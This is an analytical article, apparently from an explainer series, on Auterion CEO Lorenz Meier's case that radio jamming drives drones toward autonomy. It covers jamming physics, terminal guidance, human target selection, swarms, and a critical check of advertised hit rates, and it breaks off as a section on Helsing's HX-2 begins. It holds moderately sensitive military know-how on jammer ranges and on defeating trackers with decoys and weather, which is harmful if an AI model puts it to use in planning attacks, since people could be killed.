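# Lorenz Meier's argument that jamming pushes military drones toward autonomy

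## Who is Lorenz Meier, and what does jamming do to a drone?

Lorenz Meier is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Auterion, a company in Arlington, Virginia, that makes software for drones. Since 2024 he has argued that electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment, pushes military drones toward autonomy. His main example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone in Ukraine, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by live video from its camera. Russian units defend themselves by jamming, which means transmitting radio noise so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal it needs. If the noise is strong enough, the pilot loses the drone. Meier concludes that onboard software must finish the attack when the radio link fails and navigate when satellite positioning fails.

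The British think tank RUSI estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing as many as 10,000 drones a month, mainly to Russian jamming, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *What is Drone Jamming and How Can it Be Countered?*. Auterion sells the remedy Meier recommends, which is a reason to check his claims about it, but he has worked on self-flying drones since 2008 and knows the subject well.

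### From a student project to strike drones

In 2008 Meier was a master's student at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal technology institute, and wanted to make a small drone fly itself by computer vision. The equipment did not exist, so he recruited 14 fellow students to build it. According to Auterion's own history, they worked day and night for nine months and won the indoor autonomy category of the European Micro Air Vehicle competition in 2009. The team called itself Pixhawk and gave the same name to the autopilot it designed, a circuit board that reads a drone's sensors and controls its motors. It also produced MAVLink, a protocol that drones and ground stations use to exchange commands and flight data. In 2011 it added PX4, the flight software that runs on the autopilot and keeps the aircraft stable and on course. PX4 was the fourth rewrite, and the team threw away three years of work to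 make it.

They released the software as open source, so anyone can use and change it. In 2017 Meier received his doctorate from ETH, according to his speaker biography on Sched, and founded Auterion with Kevin Sartori to build a business on PX4.

Meier was working toward drones that need no radio link before the company existed, and more than a decade before he sold them as an answer to jamming. Meier, Tanskanen and colleagues (2012), in *PIXHAWK*, described a four-rotor drone with a computer powerful enough to process all its camera images on board, "without the requirement for a constant data link to a ground station". The drone found its position from printed markers on the floor, so the conditions were very different from those on a battlefield.

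Auterion began with delivery and mapping drones, and its code of ethics once ruled out weapons. An undated article by Greater Zurich Area, the region's business-promotion agency, mentions this exclusion and reports that the US Defense Department had made PX4 the standard for the army's small reconnaissance drones. So the company had a military user early on but excluded weapons. Nobody can enforce such a limit on open-source code, however. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*, the Swiss broadcaster RTS had reported by the spring of 2024 that the Israeli army used PX4 and that the software had turned up in Ukrainian drones. Auterion replied that people could use its open-source software for military purposes, as they could any dual-use technology.

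Two months later the company entered the weapons business itself. On 27 June 2024 Auterion (2024) announced Skynode S, a small onboard computer and flight controller for strike drones, and said that Ukrainian forces had already used it in combat. The company had recently moved its headquarters from Zurich to Arlington. "We see ourselves as a war tech company," Meier told a defence conference the next year (Resilience Media, *Auterion Raises €130M, Unveils Long-Range Strike Drone*, 2025). Most recently, on 20 November 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian company SkyFall agreed to set up a joint venture to build strike drones in Germany (hartpunkt, *Auterion und SkyFall wollen Shrike-Strike-Drohnen nun auch in Deutschland fertigen*, 2026).

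### Duty or sales

Meier explains the change as a duty. He told Magill (2024), in *Auterion’s Skynode S Counters Russian Jamming*, that technology companies have "a moral imperative, a moral obligation" to support liberal democracies and the forces that protect them. Following the same reasoning, Auterion now promises in its *Code of ethics* not to withhold its technology from democratic institutions and to work only with elected governments in countries with a free press. When the Swiss public news service Swissinfo asked him which countries qualify, for its article *Switzerland’s drone dilemma*, Meier would name only Ukraine and the United States. In February 2026 he gave McElroy (2026) a more strategic reason in *Ukraine’s drone war ignites European production drive*, saying that the West had lost its deterrence and had to rebuild it in a world where hard power is decisive.

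Romeo Durscher, who served on Auterion's US management team from 2021 to 2023, told Swissinfo that the company had struggled to sell to fire brigades and other public safety services, and that investors wanted to see a market worth many millions. He therefore thought it "almost a no-brainer" that Auterion would end up at the front in Eastern Europe. He said the phrase five years earlier had been technology for peaceful purposes, and now it was technology to protect democracy, which he called "a feel-good statement".

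Durscher left the year before the Skynode S announcement, so his account is better evidence of the company's trouble finding buyers than of the decision itself. In its release, Auterion attributed the change to "customers' needs and requests", which fits his story and Meier's equally well. The reversal in the code of ethics, from a rule against weapons to a rule against withholding technology from democracies, is harder to explain. Commercial need would explain it, and so would the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, which changed many people's minds about arms. Meier may have had both reasons, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

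### The Swiss export question

Auterion kept a research office in Zurich, so its turn to weapons raised legal questions in Switzerland. The country interprets its neutrality obligations under the Hague Convention as banning weapons exports to countries at war. It is unclear whether the ban covers PX4. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, which enforces export controls, told RTS that open-source tools seem at first glance to be exempt from those controls. It added that software with a use in war is among the goods whose export the government banned after the 2022 invasion.

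The company answered that its Zurich staff work only on civilian business. The economics ministry confirmed to Swissinfo that Swiss export law covers whatever they develop there, regardless of where the company has its headquarters. But Andrew Reddie, who runs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, told Swissinfo that governments find export controls hard to enforce on software, and that engineers abroad can easily develop a civilian program into a military one. ETH Zurich said it has no influence over the business decisions of a private company.

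Swiss policy has since moved closer to Auterion's position. The government launched a drone task force in the same month as the Skynode S announcement, and armasuisse's *Taskforce Drones* (2026) describes the aim as a Swiss drone industry that increasingly turns to military applications. Auterion was one of three companies in the task force's December 2025 trials, DroneXL (2026) reported. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 percent of voters approved easier arms exports to 36 partner states. Those states will no longer always need Swiss consent to re-export the material, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Direct deliveries to countries at war, including Ukraine, remain illegal, according to Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026). But Swiss military equipment could now reach Ukraine through a partner state,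 provided Switzerland does not require that state to promise not to re-export it.

### The three signals

An FPV drone may depend on three radio signals. The first is the control link, which carries the pilot's commands. When it fails, the drone may crash, fly back to its starting point or hover until its battery runs out, according to Mobility Engineering Technology.

The video link runs the other way, from the drone's camera to the pilot's goggles or screen. A pilot who can't see the drone directly has nothing else to steer by. *SoK* (2019), a survey of research on drone security, includes an experiment in which jamming the video channel alone stopped an operator from manoeuvring a drone that was out of sight.

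Satellite positioning systems such as GPS give the drone its location. In another study from the same survey, GPS jamming made drones drift, left them hard to control and disabled the return-to-home function. A drone that loses its control link may try to fly home, but if satellite signals are jammed too, it cannot find home. On a short flight with clear video, a pilot can follow roads and tree lines and has little need for satellites, but a drone crossing a long distance by itself depends heavily on them.

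*UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security for civilian drones, draws the same distinction as Meier. An autonomous drone that temporarily loses its control and video links cannot receive new instructions, but it continues its mission. The survey rates the loss as far more critical for a drone with less autonomy.

### Why the final approach is the weak point

Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators, compares jamming to a building site where two workers shout instructions to each other and an intruder turns up with a megaphone. How loud the megaphone sounds depends on how far away it is, and here the arithmetic is simple. In free space, with nothing in the way, a transmitter's power spreads over the surface of an ever larger sphere. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so at twice the distance a receiver picks up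 a quarter of the power. For a drone that hears both its operator and a jammer, this gives:

jammer's strength ÷ operator's strength = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose the operator and the jammer transmit at equal power, with the operator 10 km from the drone and the jammer 1 km from it. The jammer is ten times closer, so its signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the operator's. When the drone is 100 m from the jammer and still about 10 km from the operator, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger. In Taran's example the controller transmits at 5 watts and the jammer at 50, which makes both ratios ten times larger. A defender who puts a jammer on the target can therefore count on the control link being at its worst just as the drone arrives. Meier told Magill that Ukrainian pilots face this, with jammers "on every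 trench, every tank, every vehicle".

The formula shows the trend but doesn't predict a jammer's range. On a 10 km flight, signals from two equal transmitters would be equally strong at the halfway point, 5 km from the target, but real front-line jammers have a much shorter range. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) puts the usual radius at 200 to 300 metres for models that transmit in all directions. These jammers often spread their power over many frequencies too, because drone makers keep moving to new ones, and a receiver tuned to one narrow channel picks up only the noise on that channel. Directional jammers concentrate their power and can reach several kilometres, but their operators must know exactly where to point them. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 250 metres in nine seconds, possibly with nobody steering it.

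Satellite positioning is much easier to jam than a control link. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, some 2,000 times farther away than a jammer at 10 km, so at equal power the jammer's signal would arrive about four million times stronger. GPS denial, in which a receiver gets no satellite signal, a false one or one too weak to use, can therefore cover a wide area, while control-link jamming is more local.

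A jammer acts only on receivers, and the receiver for a drone's video is at the ground station, as the textbook *EW 102* explains. A jammer on the target therefore has to reach the pilot's antenna to disrupt the video. On the same 10 km flight with equal transmitters, the picture reaches that antenna four times stronger than the noise when the drone is halfway to the target. When the drone arrives, it and the jammer are both about 10 km from the pilot, so the picture and noise are roughly equal in strength, whereas on the control link the noise is 10,000 times stronger than the signal. The video gets worse gradually during the flight because the drone is moving away from its pilot. A more powerful jammer, or one aimed at the pilot, could still block the video, as could a jammer near a relay aircraft if the pilot uses such an aircraft to pick up the video close to the front.

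Meier described this more loosely in the interview with Magill, saying of a tank, "As you close in on it, your video link gets jammed." If the jammer is on the tank and the pilot is many kilometres back, the textbook geometry makes this a better description of the control link than of the video. Later in the interview he named another cause: near the ground, trees, buildings and the curve of the Earth block the radio waves. He spoke of flights of more than a dozen miles, about 19 km. Over perfectly flat land, with the pilot's antenna two metres up, a drone at that distance drops below the radio horizon at a height of around 11 metres, and an attack on a vehicle has to end lower than that. Whether the cause is jamming or blocked radio waves, the pilot loses the picture in the last seconds, and software that can finish the attack alone is useful. The part of the case for autonomy that rests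 on blocked radio waves would therefore hold even without jamming.

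## How does Meier's answer to jamming work, and what is left to the human?

Meier has made his case in pieces, in interviews from 2024 to 2026. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Jammers sit on the trenches, tanks and vehicles that Ukrainian drones attack.
2. As a drone closes in on such a target, its radio link fails.
3. A human pilot who loses the link loses the target.
4. Software that has already locked on to the target needs no link and keeps steering.

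Meier's answer is that the drone should carry software that takes over before the link fails. The first two premises of this argument come from his 2024 conversation with Magill. He combined the other two premises in February 2026, when he told McElroy that a drone with disrupted video "still hits the target, whereas a human pilot would lose the target".

Meier's answer to jamming works only after lock-on, when the software starts to follow a marked target by itself. Until then, his drone needs its pilot and radio link as much as any other FPV drone does.

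### From the mark to the impact

Terminal guidance steers the drone automatically during the last part of an attack, after a person has marked the target. Auterion's version runs on Skynode S, a circuit board smaller than a hand. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target on the video feed, taps it on the screen and switches on the guidance.

From then on, the software stores what the marked patch of the image looks like, searches for that patch in the next frame and measures how far it has shifted. If the patch has moved left, the flight controller turns the drone left, and the software repeats the process with the next frame. All of this happens on board. The drone doesn't need to send pictures to the pilot or receive commands, so losing the link no longer matters.

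Ukrainian companies sell similar systems. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes a demonstration by a firm called The Fourth Law. The pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square closed around it. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone.

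CSIS splits automatic target recognition into three tasks: detecting that something is there, classifying what it is, and tracking it. In the system Meier described in 2024, the operator detects and classifies, and the software only tracks. It can follow a tank without identifying it as one. This makes the programming easier and keeps the decision about what to attack with a person.

Whether any of this defeats a jammer depends on how far from the target the drone can lock on. In July 2025, while announcing a Pentagon-funded order of 33,000 kits for Ukraine, Meier put that range at up to a kilometre, even for moving targets. RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost*, which summarises a Financial Times report, attributes the figure to him and refers to "tracking" a target at that distance. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine* says the drones can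 "accurately engage" moving targets from a kilometre away, which is a stronger claim because hitting a target is harder than following it on camera. Neither outlet gives the size of the target, the weather or the number of attempts.

If the figure is right, it leaves a comfortable margin against the common jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h that locks on at 1 km has 27 seconds before it comes within 250 metres of the target, compared with less than two seconds if it locks on at 300 metres. But a seven-metre tank seen from a kilometre away spans only 0.4 degrees, slightly less than the full moon, so the tracker has very little visual detail at first.

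A kilometre is in line with what others in the industry report. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier systems, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. These figures come largely from people who make or use the systems, though. A directional jammer that reaches several kilometres would also still break the link before the drone was close enough to recognise its target.

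### Finding the way without satellites

Terminal guidance covers roughly the last kilometre, but a long-range drone first has to reach the target area, often without GPS. Meier's answer is vision-based navigation, which works out the drone's position from camera images instead of satellite signals.

One way to navigate without GPS is visual odometry. The software compares each image of the ground with the one before, estimates how far the drone has moved, and adds up the movements, along with their errors. If the distance estimate is off by 2 percent, the calculated position is off by 2 km after 100 km and by 32 km after 1,600 km. Random errors partly cancel out, but a constant one, such as that caused by a slightly wrong estimate of the drone's height, doesn't.

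Matching the ground to a stored map removes the accumulated error. The drone carries satellite images of its route and searches them for the place its camera shows. A match gives the drone's position however far it has flown, and drift starts again from zero. With a match every 5 km, a 2 percent drift stays below 100 metres, plus any error in the match itself. Odometry in turn narrows down which part of the map the software has to search.

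In June 2024 Meier told Breaking Defense, in an interview reposted as *Skynode S*, that the board could run such map-matching software. He said it could also work with jamming-resistant GPS antennas and with sensors that determine position from radio beacons. These help because camera navigation needs ground with recognisable features. CSIS reports that drones made by the American company Skydio could at first navigate by camera only below 30 metres, because images from higher up had too few features, and that Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

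CSIS reports that Ukraine's long-range drones already navigate by matching camera images to stored satellite and terrain data, on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints and across a 60 km belt of Russian jammers. But when CSIS studied the Lyutyi, which is reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful strikes on Russian refineries, its operators still flew most of the final approach by hand. A drone can evidently use the navigation part of Meier's answer without automating the final approach.

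### What Artemis tested

The Artemis project combined both halves in one aircraft. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, received 165 proposals and gave contracts to four companies, according to its *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025). It wanted cheap attack drones with a range of 50 to 300 km or more that work without satellite positioning and with poor or broken data links. Auterion entered with a Ukrainian drone maker whose name it keeps secret.

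In October 2025 Auterion (2025) announced that it had completed the project and that government evaluators had signed off after flight tests in Ukraine. The tests covered ground launch, navigation with and without GPS, long-range transit and "terminal engagement". The company says the drone has a range of up to 1,000 miles (1,600 km) and carries a warhead of up to 40 kg. It claims "pinpoint accuracy" but did not publish how far from the target the drones landed, the number of flights or the distances flown.

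In *Jammed and confused*, Albon (2025) reports watching two of the competitors test their drones in Alaska in June 2025, on a range where testers jammed the signals. AeroVironment's drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. Dragoon's flew past its target and caught fire. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, warned that it was too early to distinguish the effects of jamming from software bugs. Auterion's entry was absent because the Ukrainian partners were testing at home.

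Those failures make the sign-off more impressive, since they show that not every contractor's drone could navigate and attack under jamming. But the Alaska trial did not test Auterion's drone against the same jammers, and a sign-off doesn't show by how much a drone passed.

### "Can't be jammed"

Meier told Breaking Defense that the terminal guidance is "all fully automated and can't be jammed". The Defense Post's *Auterion Unveils Drone Tech That Can Bypass Enemy Jamming* (2024) repeated the phrase within days.

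Taken literally, his claim is right, because the drone no longer needs a radio receiver after lock-on. But the claim does not extend from terminal guidance to the whole drone, because a jammer that breaks the link before lock-on can still stop the attack. One version of Auterion's June 2024 release promised "immunity to jamming" for its software in general. Another version of the same passage left those words out, which is more accurate. In 2026 the company described Skynode S to Janes more narrowly still, as providing terminal guidance, including where satellite and radio links are denied.

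A defender who can't jam the guidance can still try to defeat the camera. CSIS lists decoys, camouflage, fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense cities as problems for target recognition. An inflatable tank fools the operator into marking it, and the tracker then follows the decoy. Camouflage may hide a vehicle from the operator before it is marked and blur its outline for the tracker afterwards. Fog removes the contrast that both need. A thermal camera helps at night, but CSIS says bad weather degrades infrared sensors too.

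Meier replies that Auterion has "a really, really good computer vision tracker" that can follow a target "even if it moves, if it turns, if anything changes". He admitted to setbacks during six intense months of development. Turning is difficult to handle because a tank looks different from the front and from the side, so a tracker that used only the first image would soon lose it. The tracker therefore has to update its picture of the target during the flight. But if the tank passes behind a tree, the updated picture may gradually become one of the tree.

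Meier's reply is reasonable for targets that move or turn. But "if anything changes" would also have to include fog and smoke, and he offered no test results for those. A good lock also doesn't guarantee a destroyed target. Operators told CSIS that current systems strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so they will probably hit a tank but may miss its weakest point.

### The decision that stays with a person

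A person designates the target, and the software does everything after that. "We're not picking targets autonomously," Meier said in the same 2024 interview, "because that is a whole new set of ethical considerations." He repeated this limit to the Financial Times in 2025 and to McElroy in 2026.

Meier has compared the arrangement to the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that steers itself after a soldier has chosen the target. The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use*, which draws on a Forbes report, quotes him as saying, "I would have serious concerns about anything more autonomous." He added that there was still a lot to do without letting drones pick targets.

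The comparison is fair on the main point, since in both cases a person selects one object and the weapon goes after it. But the drone is much slower. It takes about half a minute to fly a kilometre, long enough for a crew to surrender or for a civilian car to stop beside the target. CSIS describes the operator's power to override the software as part of how Ukraine keeps humans in control. However, an override needs a working link, and terminal guidance is used because the link may be dead by then. Meier therefore leaves the human one decision, the choice of target, which can't be reversed once jamming has cut the link.

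### If the link fails before lock-on

If a jammer breaks the link 3 km from the front, before the operator has found a target to mark, the drone can turn back or hold its course in case the link returns. The "cruise control" mode of VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, gets drones through jammed areas by holding their course. The drone can also navigate to a fixed target, such as a building, if someone chose one before launch. A fibre-optic drone receives its commands through a thin cable, so jamming can't break its link. But if the target is a vehicle that nobody has located yet and the drone's radio link does not return, only a drone that selects its own target can finish the attack.

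Meier's four premises don't rule out letting software choose the target. If software should do whatever a jammed pilot can't, it should also choose the target when a jammed pilot can't. Meier stops short of this for an ethical reason that is separate from the premises. There is nothing wrong with that, but it means that more jamming increases the pressure to abandon his limit.

Meier could make a good practical case for leaving the choice of target to a human. A drone that locks on from outside the short range of most vehicle jammers can already complete many of the attacks that jamming would have stopped. Letting it choose targets as well would add fewer successful attacks, at a much higher risk of killing the wrong people. This case becomes weaker if long-range jammers become common.

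Some of Auterion's plans from 2024 were already close to the limit. The Decoder reported that its drones could recognise and attack a chosen part of an oil refinery. A person still chooses the target, but does so before launch. The company was also working on an upgrade that homes in on radio and radar signals. Breaking Defense explained that a user could load a library of enemy transmissions and send the drone in the general direction of a radar or jammer to find and destroy it. The person chooses a type of target and a rough area, and the software picks the individual target. American anti-radar missiles have done this since the 1980s, but it still comes close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

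Others have gone past the limit. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test of fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The test took place two years before the article, so around the time Meier was voicing his concerns. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reported on a Swedish drone that chose its target using a map a human had drawn.

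### Swarms

Meier's later statements are harder to reconcile with his 2024 position, which left the choice of target to the operator. In September 2025 his company launched Nemyx, software that lets drones from different manufacturers attack as a group. In the announcement by Auterion (2025), Meier said it "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats". Identifying and ranking threats are both part of choosing a target.

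In the demonstrations, humans seem to keep more control than the slogan suggests. Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that an operator used a swarm to spot four vehicles during an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, and that the drones engaged the vehicles independently once they had been designated. In Munich a month later, human operators set the target while Nemyx handled the timing and divided the targets among ten drones, Resilience Media reported. "Software has to do the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions," Meier said in the release by Auterion (2025). In a live-fire test in Florida, a single operator authorised strikes by three drones on three targets, according to a company release in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026).

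All this is consistent if the software proposes targets and a person approves them. Whether approval is a real choice then depends on how much time the person has. After the Florida test, Meier said the aim was "collapsing the kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, so that a strike lands before the enemy has time to respond. An operator can look at each target when there are only three. But Meier told Rozouvan that the software scales far beyond current tests, and its design allows for hundreds of drones. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 100 targets would need almost 17 minutes. The attack would have to wait that long unless the operator approved targets in batches, barely looking at them.

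Jamming has also become a smaller part of Meier's reasoning. In *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test* (Biggs, 2026), he based his case for swarms on a shortage of people. Ukraine has a huge pool of trained FPV pilots, he said, but the United States, Britain and Germany can't build one quickly: "You can’t have 10,000 FPV pilots."

Swarms bring back some dependence on radio, because the drones have to communicate with each other. Meier explained that July to Biggs (2026), in *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*, that Auterion's systems communicate directly, without a central station. The drones can therefore keep sharing information when the ground station is out of reach. Short distances between drones make these links harder to jam. If two drones are 100 metres apart and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power, each receives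 its neighbour's signal four times as strongly as the jamming.

When CSIS wrote its study, Ukrainian swarms were small experiments. By September 2026, Ukraine was already using swarm systems, according to Fink and Westlake's *NATO Drones* (2026). McElroy had reported in February that each drone in a swarm "makes its own choices", but in the same article Meier insisted that a human operator decides on the target. Both can be true if the drones choose only their routes and timing.

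Meier is now applying the same software to interceptors, which attack other drones. He told Biggs that a soldier currently points the interceptor at an identified target and launches it. He called this the "crawl" phase of a "crawl, walk, run" plan that leads to fixed launchers and closer integration with air defence. In October 2026 Auterion presented a vertical launch system for drones from several manufacturers, according to CPM Defence Network's *Auterion Nemyx* (2026). An interceptor in such a launcher may have only minutes to meet an incoming swarm, so a human will have less time to choose each target than the soldier in the field does.

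## What hit rates has Meier claimed, and what supports them?

Autonomy, Meier's remedy for jamming, is worth adopting only if software that finishes an attack hits more often than a pilot who may lose the link to the drone. The usual measure is the hit rate, or hits divided by attempts. Meier and his company released two sets of figures in the summer of 2024.

In its release of 27 June, Auterion (2024) said Skynode S was "boosting success rates from 20% to over 90%". According to The Decoder, which drew on a Forbes report, Meier said the guided drones had hit 100 percent of the time in their first deployments in Ukraine, compared with 20 to 40 percent for manually flown drones that lose their connection to jamming. He didn't expect the rate to stay that high, but he expected it to remain well above the rate for drones without autonomy.

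His caveat makes his 100 percent easier to believe than the release's "over 90%", which has no caveat. But neither source gives the number of attacks, the kinds of target, the weather or the strength of the jamming. The release mentions "hundreds of test flights and successful front-line engagements", but doesn't give separate totals for flights and engagements or the number of failures.

### Two versions of one release

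Auterion's website has two versions of the June 2024 release, and only one includes the percentages. In that version, Auterion also calls Skynode S "immune" to jamming without qualification. In the other, on a page dated 28 June, the company claims only "unprecedented accuracy and success rates" and limits the immunity to the "terminal approach phase".

The two texts don't show which came first. The company may have cut the figures because someone doubted them, or added them because the vaguer text seemed weak. Either way, it published one version without committing to a number.

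The trade site UAS Vision reprinted the version with percentages under the title *Skynode S*, with no attribution except "Source: Press Release" at the bottom. Defense Advancement, another trade publication, ran the version without percentages and attributed the claim of unprecedented accuracy to Auterion.

### From the release to the news

Within about a week, The Defense Post also attributed the figure to the developer, but gave it as "up to 90 percent of the time" rather than "over 90%", which made 90% a maximum instead of a minimum.

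The Decoder's article reported Meier's 100 percent hit rate as a result from deployments, but the summary box above it said the result came from "tests". The Decoder's later article about Auterion's partnership with the German arms maker Rheinmetall, *Ukraine's drone lessons spur Rheinmetall and US firm to standardize autonomous tech*, mentioned only tests and left out Meier's caveat, though it still named Auterion as the source. "Tests" suggests that somebody fixed the conditions in advance and counted every attempt, which Meier had not claimed.

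The word "immune" was still being used after the percentages no longer were. In September 2026 the German news agency dpa-AFX reported on the long-range drones that Auterion builds with the Ukrainian company Airlogix. *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026) opens by stating as fact that AI makes the system immune to jammers. A later subheading says more cautiously that AI is supposed to get the drone to its target despite electronic defences.

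After the Pentagon ordered 33,000 Auterion kits for Ukraine in 2025, Khomenko, in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*, assumed a "conservative" effectiveness of 70 to 80 percent and calculated that the kits could intercept 23,000 to 26,000 enemy drones, or more than 29,000 at 90 percent. The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on every kit going into an interceptor and every interceptor finding an enemy drone. Auterion had sold the kits for strike drones, and RBC-Ukraine quotes Meier describing their purpose as "target-specific missions and swarm use". A hit rate against trucks and tanks also can't be assumed to hold against aircraft in flight.

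### How much does a perfect record prove?

Suppose Meier's first deployments consisted of ten attacks and all ten hit. A drone with a true hit rate of 80 percent would still produce a perfect record about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Ten hits in ten attempts rule out a hit rate below 74 percent, by the usual statistical convention of rejecting any rate that would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. Auterion would need 29 hits in 29 attempts to rule out rates below 90 percent. Both calculations assume that the early attacks resembled later ones, but crews trying a new weapon may well pick clear days and easy targets, so Meier was right to expect the hit rate to drop.

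The definition of an attempt matters even more. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 reach lock-on, and 54 of those hit. The hit rate is 90 percent per lock-on and 54 percent per launch, and a company could honestly advertise either.

At least one of Auterion's competitors measures its hit rate from lock-on. In *Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies*, Marson and Michaels (2024) reported that Oleksiy Babenko, founder of the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone, claimed about nine hits in ten "once autopilot is engaged". He added that Russian jammers had recently begun to cut the video signal that pilots need to reach the strike zone. His hit rate would exclude drones lost that way, because their autopilot had not yet been engaged.

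Auterion has not said how it calculates its hit rates. If its 20 percent is a rate per launch and its 90 percent a rate per lock-on, the improvement looks far bigger than it is. In the example above, the fair comparison would be 20 percent with 54 percent. The Decoder's wording could also mean that Meier's 20 to 40 percent covers only manual drones that lost their link. In that case, the comparison would favour guided drones, because it would set all of them against only the jammed manual ones.

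### How often piloted drones hit

The starting figure of 20 percent is plausible. Pilots told Marson and Michaels that about one in five FPV drones hits its target, depending on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that the hit rate is 10 to 15 percent for most cheap FPV missions, but 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled operators. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate for manual drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

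Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept his own statistics during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 percent of sorties succeeded. He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone hit its intended target and the warhead exploded. When he includes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or interference, the rate drops to between 20 and 30 percent. The team must therefore have declined between about 30 and 53 percent of all requests.

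Most sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone, had already hit. Jajcay estimates that fewer than 10% of missions achieved a precision strike that no other weapon could have made.

Jajcay's figures allow a rough check on Auterion's. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. If terminal guidance had saved all of those sorties and each had hit its target, the success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent. Ukrainian jammers and signals from other drones each caused about 3 percent of sorties to fail, and saving those too would have brought the rate to 80 percent. In about another 10 percent, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed to explode, which guidance software can't fix. No guidance system could therefore have raised the team's success rate above 90 percent unless duds counted as hits, which Jajcay's definition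 excludes.

The 74 to 80 percent figure is generous, since some of the jammed drones would probably have gone down before the pilot had a target to mark. It is still close to the CSIS estimate that automated guidance raises the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS describes this as making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which is conservative, since its own ranges imply an increase of 3.5 to 8 times.

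CSIS took these rates from interviews rather than measuring them, and several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. The manufacturers among them have an obvious interest in a high figure. The soldiers have less of one, but people who work together may be repeating the same number to each other. The definition of success is also looser than Jajcay's, since a strike within a "reasonable radius" is enough. The estimate supports Meier's claim that guidance helps a great deal, but not the figure of "over 90%".

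David Axe, who writes about the war, argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. He cites as evidence the relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys since the spring of 2026. These attacks show that guided drones can hit moving vehicles, but calculating a hit rate also requires a count of the drones that missed.

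### What depends on the number

The cost per hit depends on the exact hit rate. *Auterion to equip 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones with precision guidance tech* (Sawers, 2026) reports that Meier put the price of the 50,000 guided drones in Auterion's July 2026 contract at roughly $2,050 each, including ground stations and overheads. Jajcay's sorties cost about $500 each in materiel, or $2,500 per hit at a 20 percent hit rate. A $2,050 drone has to hit 82 percent of the time to match that. It costs about $2,280 per hit at a 90 percent hit rate and about $3,800 at 54 percent.

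The comparison is unfair to Auterion in some ways, because Jajcay's $500 leaves out ground equipment, and a guided drone can attack targets that a jammed pilot couldn't hit. Guidance can also make up for a shortage of skilled pilots. Meier told Magill that "you don't need to be a skilled FPV pilot to hit a target", and one pilot told Auterion that the work had become boring.

This advantage may explain a disagreement about Ukrainian guidance systems. Their developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate, but a National Guard drone commander who goes by "Michael" disputed that this beats a human. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article by David Hambling, reports his view that a skilled pilot with good equipment can do as well. His unit had tried automatic guidance "a couple of times" with inconclusive results, because it locked on only when the target stood out clearly from its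 background. Michael did not name Auterion. He and the developers could both be right if the software mainly brings an average pilot up to the level of a very good one, since it would then help an army full of new pilots a lot but add little for Michael's best crews.

Other sellers have claimed similar rates. DroneXL (2026) reports that a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, advertises more than 70 percent direct hits. The president of the American company Shield AI claimed 75 percent or more for munitions that use its software, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. Auterion's figure is at the top of this range. These claims only weakly support one another, since all the companies are selling guidance.

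### Above 90 percent in Germany, 36 percent in Ukraine

Trial results can differ widely from combat results, as a dispute over the HX-2 shows. The HX-2 is a strike drone from the German company Helsing, and its guidance works on much the same principle as Meier's.

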